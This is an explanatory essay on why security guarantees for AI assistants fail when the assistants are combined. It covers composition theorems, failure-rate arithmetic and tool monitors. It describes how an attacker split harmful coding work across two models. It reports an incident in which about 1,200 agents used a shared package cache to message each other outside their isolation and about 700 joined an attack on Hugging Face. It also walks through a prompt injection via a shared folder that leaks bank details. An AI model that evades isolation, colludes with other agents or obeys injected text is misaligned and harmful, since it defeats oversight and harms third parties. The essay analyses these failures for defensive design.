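Assistants that negotiate rely on feedback. For example, if Alice's assistant asks the airline's for a later flight, the answer changes what Alice's assistant does next. One lemma in the UC Davis lecture allows feedback if every secret message arrives only after the next public input or output. Because of this delay, when cat and dog publish their bits, some messages appear in the sender's count but not in the recipient's, which hides k again.

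McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), it requires that no secret information affect the system behaviour a public user sees. Restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected, even with feedback. But like noninterference, restrictiveness rules out an assistant that uses Alice's calendar to answer strangers.

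Weakening the property to make it more practical can make composition fail in new ways. Suppose two programs hold the same secret bit. One outputs 0 if the bit is 0 and otherwise stalls forever, and the other outputs 1 if the bit is 1 and otherwise stalls. Many practical tools would accept both, because the condition they enforce lets secrets affect whether a program makes progress. But if both run, the attacker sees the bit. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* proves that this condition can fail under composition if every program eventually gets its turn, while a stricter condition, which forbids stalls that depend on secrets, is preserved. Two assistants that decline to answer in different circumstances could leak a secret in the same way.

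### Environments that contain other assistants

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld consider the choice of environments the key to results about composition, and they allow any system of the kind they study to be an environment. The UC composition theorem has a similar requirement, because its proof builds an environment E\* that contains every session except one, and the guarantee for a single session has to cover E\*.

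Evaluations of assistants usually cover a much smaller class of environments than universal composability requires. An evaluation consisting of conversations with people provides no bound for an assistant that receives its messages from other assistants, which can react to every reply and may send thousands of messages an hour.

The proof for a system of t assistants replaces real assistants with ideal ones one at a time, so E\* has to run ideal assistants as well as real ones. Testing each assistant alongside up to t − 1 other real assistants therefore doesn't cover every environment the proof needs. Nobody can run an ideal assistant if its definition contains an undefined line, such as "choose the one that Alice would endorse", or if it is a process as large as HCH. The proof then fails at the same step as in Prabhakaran and Sahai's counterexample, where no efficient environment could run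 a second copy of the functionality. A narrow ideal, such as a spending limit, avoids this problem because anyone can run it.

An early experiment shows how much an attacker's success can depend on the other models in the environment. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied an attacker who wants working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, one of the most capable models at the time, refused to write it, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, rarely managed to. So the attacker asked Opus for a secure program, without mentioning the flaw, and then had Llama add the flaw. Over 300 tasks, the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, even when it carried out both steps.

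GPT-4, not security experts, judged the results, and all these models are now old. The gap is still too large to dismiss, but it did not appear in every combination. Another open model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and did no better when combined with the smallest Claude 3 model.

A better-behaved Opus would not have stopped this attack, because an ideal assistant that writes secure programs on request would have helped the attacker just as much. The composition theorem guarantees only that real assistants do no more harm together than ideal ones. The weakness is in the specification, and its author could look for such weaknesses with a game in which the adversary also has access to other models. However, any change that stops the attack may also stop honest programmers from getting secure code.

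### An isolation assumption that failed

The composition theorem also requires that the internal components of a session communicate with the outside only through the session's official inputs and outputs. Whether AI agents meet this requirement depends on the computers they run on. In July 2026, in a separate incident from the one at the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, intending each to work in isolation.

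The agents installed software from a shared internal repository, which apparently nobody had designed to isolate its users from one another. An agent with only the permissions needed to install a package could create directories in the repository's cache, where other agents found them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used these directories as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

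These figures are approximate because METR's data is missing a small part of the communication and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the isolation certainly failed. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached separately, so testing one properly isolated agent would not have bounded what the group could do.

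Even an ordinary package cache can therefore break a guarantee about separate sessions, just as the shared dealer broke the one for the reused one-time pad.

### How failure rates add up

Suppose the isolation works and each call to an assistant differs from the ideal by at most ε = 1/1,000 in every relevant environment. For t = 1,000 calls, the composition theorem's bound is t · ε = 1, which guarantees nothing. If each call fails independently with probability 1/1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

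To keep the total error below 1%, each call would need an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

The bound t · ε holds whether or not the failures are independent, but correlation affects how many failures occur together. If 1,000 copies of one model each have a 0.1% chance of failing, and a shared weakness makes them always fail together, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 then fail at once. The average number of failures is one, the same as if the copies failed independently. Jones and colleagues cite research from 2022 suggesting that language models' failures are correlated.

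Correlation does the most damage when assistants check each other. Suppose three assistants vote on each decision and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases:

| How the assistants fail | Wrong majorities per million decisions |
|---|---|
| Independently | 3 |
| One failure in ten comes from a weakness that all three share | about 102 |
| Always together | 1,000 |

The small shared weakness makes wrong majorities about 34 times as common as they would be if the assistants failed independently, but voting still prevents about 90% of the 1,000 errors that a single assistant would make. Developers who measure only each assistant's own failure rate cannot tell which row applies to their system.

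One failure can also cause the next. Suppose assistants work in a long chain, and each fails once in 1,000 times if its input is sound but 90% of the time if the previous assistant failed. The long-run failure rate p then satisfies

p = 0.001 · (1 − p) + 0.9 · p,

which gives p ≈ 1%. A chain of 1,000 calls therefore contains about ten failures on average instead of one. The UC bound allows for this because ε must hold in every environment, including one in which the previous assistant has failed. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs doesn't.

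### Limits that software can enforce

Guarantees that do not depend on the model are much easier to combine. If payment software stops each of ten assistants from spending more than $400, together they can spend at most $4,000. This holds even if all ten fail at once or collude, as long as the payment software works and the assistants have no other way to pay.

Such limits have to be set for the group as a whole. If four assistants may each reveal a different digit of Alice's four-digit PIN, together they can reveal all of it. MAGIQ, the system of Avizheh and colleagues, therefore lets users set an overall budget of messages and time for a task in which one agent coordinates several others. Its proof holds even if the adversary coordinates all the corrupted agents and copies them onto other devices. But MAGIQ can count only the messages that pass through it, so its budgets would not have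 limited messages left in a package cache.

Limits on tools are harder to combine. Dongol's composition theorem combines an agent with its own monitor, not with other agents. Suppose one agent summarises Alice's emails and saves the summaries in a shared folder. Before the agent reads the first email, its monitor withdraws every tool that could send anything to an outsider. A second agent has Alice's bank details, reads the folder and can send messages. Its monitor treats the folder as trusted and leaves the sending tool available.

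Each agent is relatively secure by itself. The first sends nothing to an attacker, and the second doesn't read anything that its monitor classifies as untrusted. But the attacker can email an instruction that the first agent copies into the folder. The second agent may then follow it and send the attacker the bank details.

Writing down what each component assumes about its surroundings can reveal this problem in advance. *Hypercontracts* (2021) does this for information flow in digital systems. In its example, a system's output must not depend on a secret input as long as the surroundings mark the user as unprivileged. The contract for a combined system follows from the contracts of its components. For Alice's agents, the second agent's contract would protect her bank details only if no outsider's text reached the folder. The first agent cannot ensure this, so the combined system has no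 guarantee.

The monitors could restore the guarantee by marking everything the first agent writes as untrusted. The second agent would then lose its sending tool before it opened the folder. The restriction would also spread to every agent that reads the second agent's files. In an office where all the assistants share a calendar, one assistant that reads email could leave the others unable to send anything. To avoid this, someone has to decide when a text is safe enough to unmark. A program can decide this for a date or a price, but a paragraph of ordinary language takes judgment, and a person or a model may judge wrongly.
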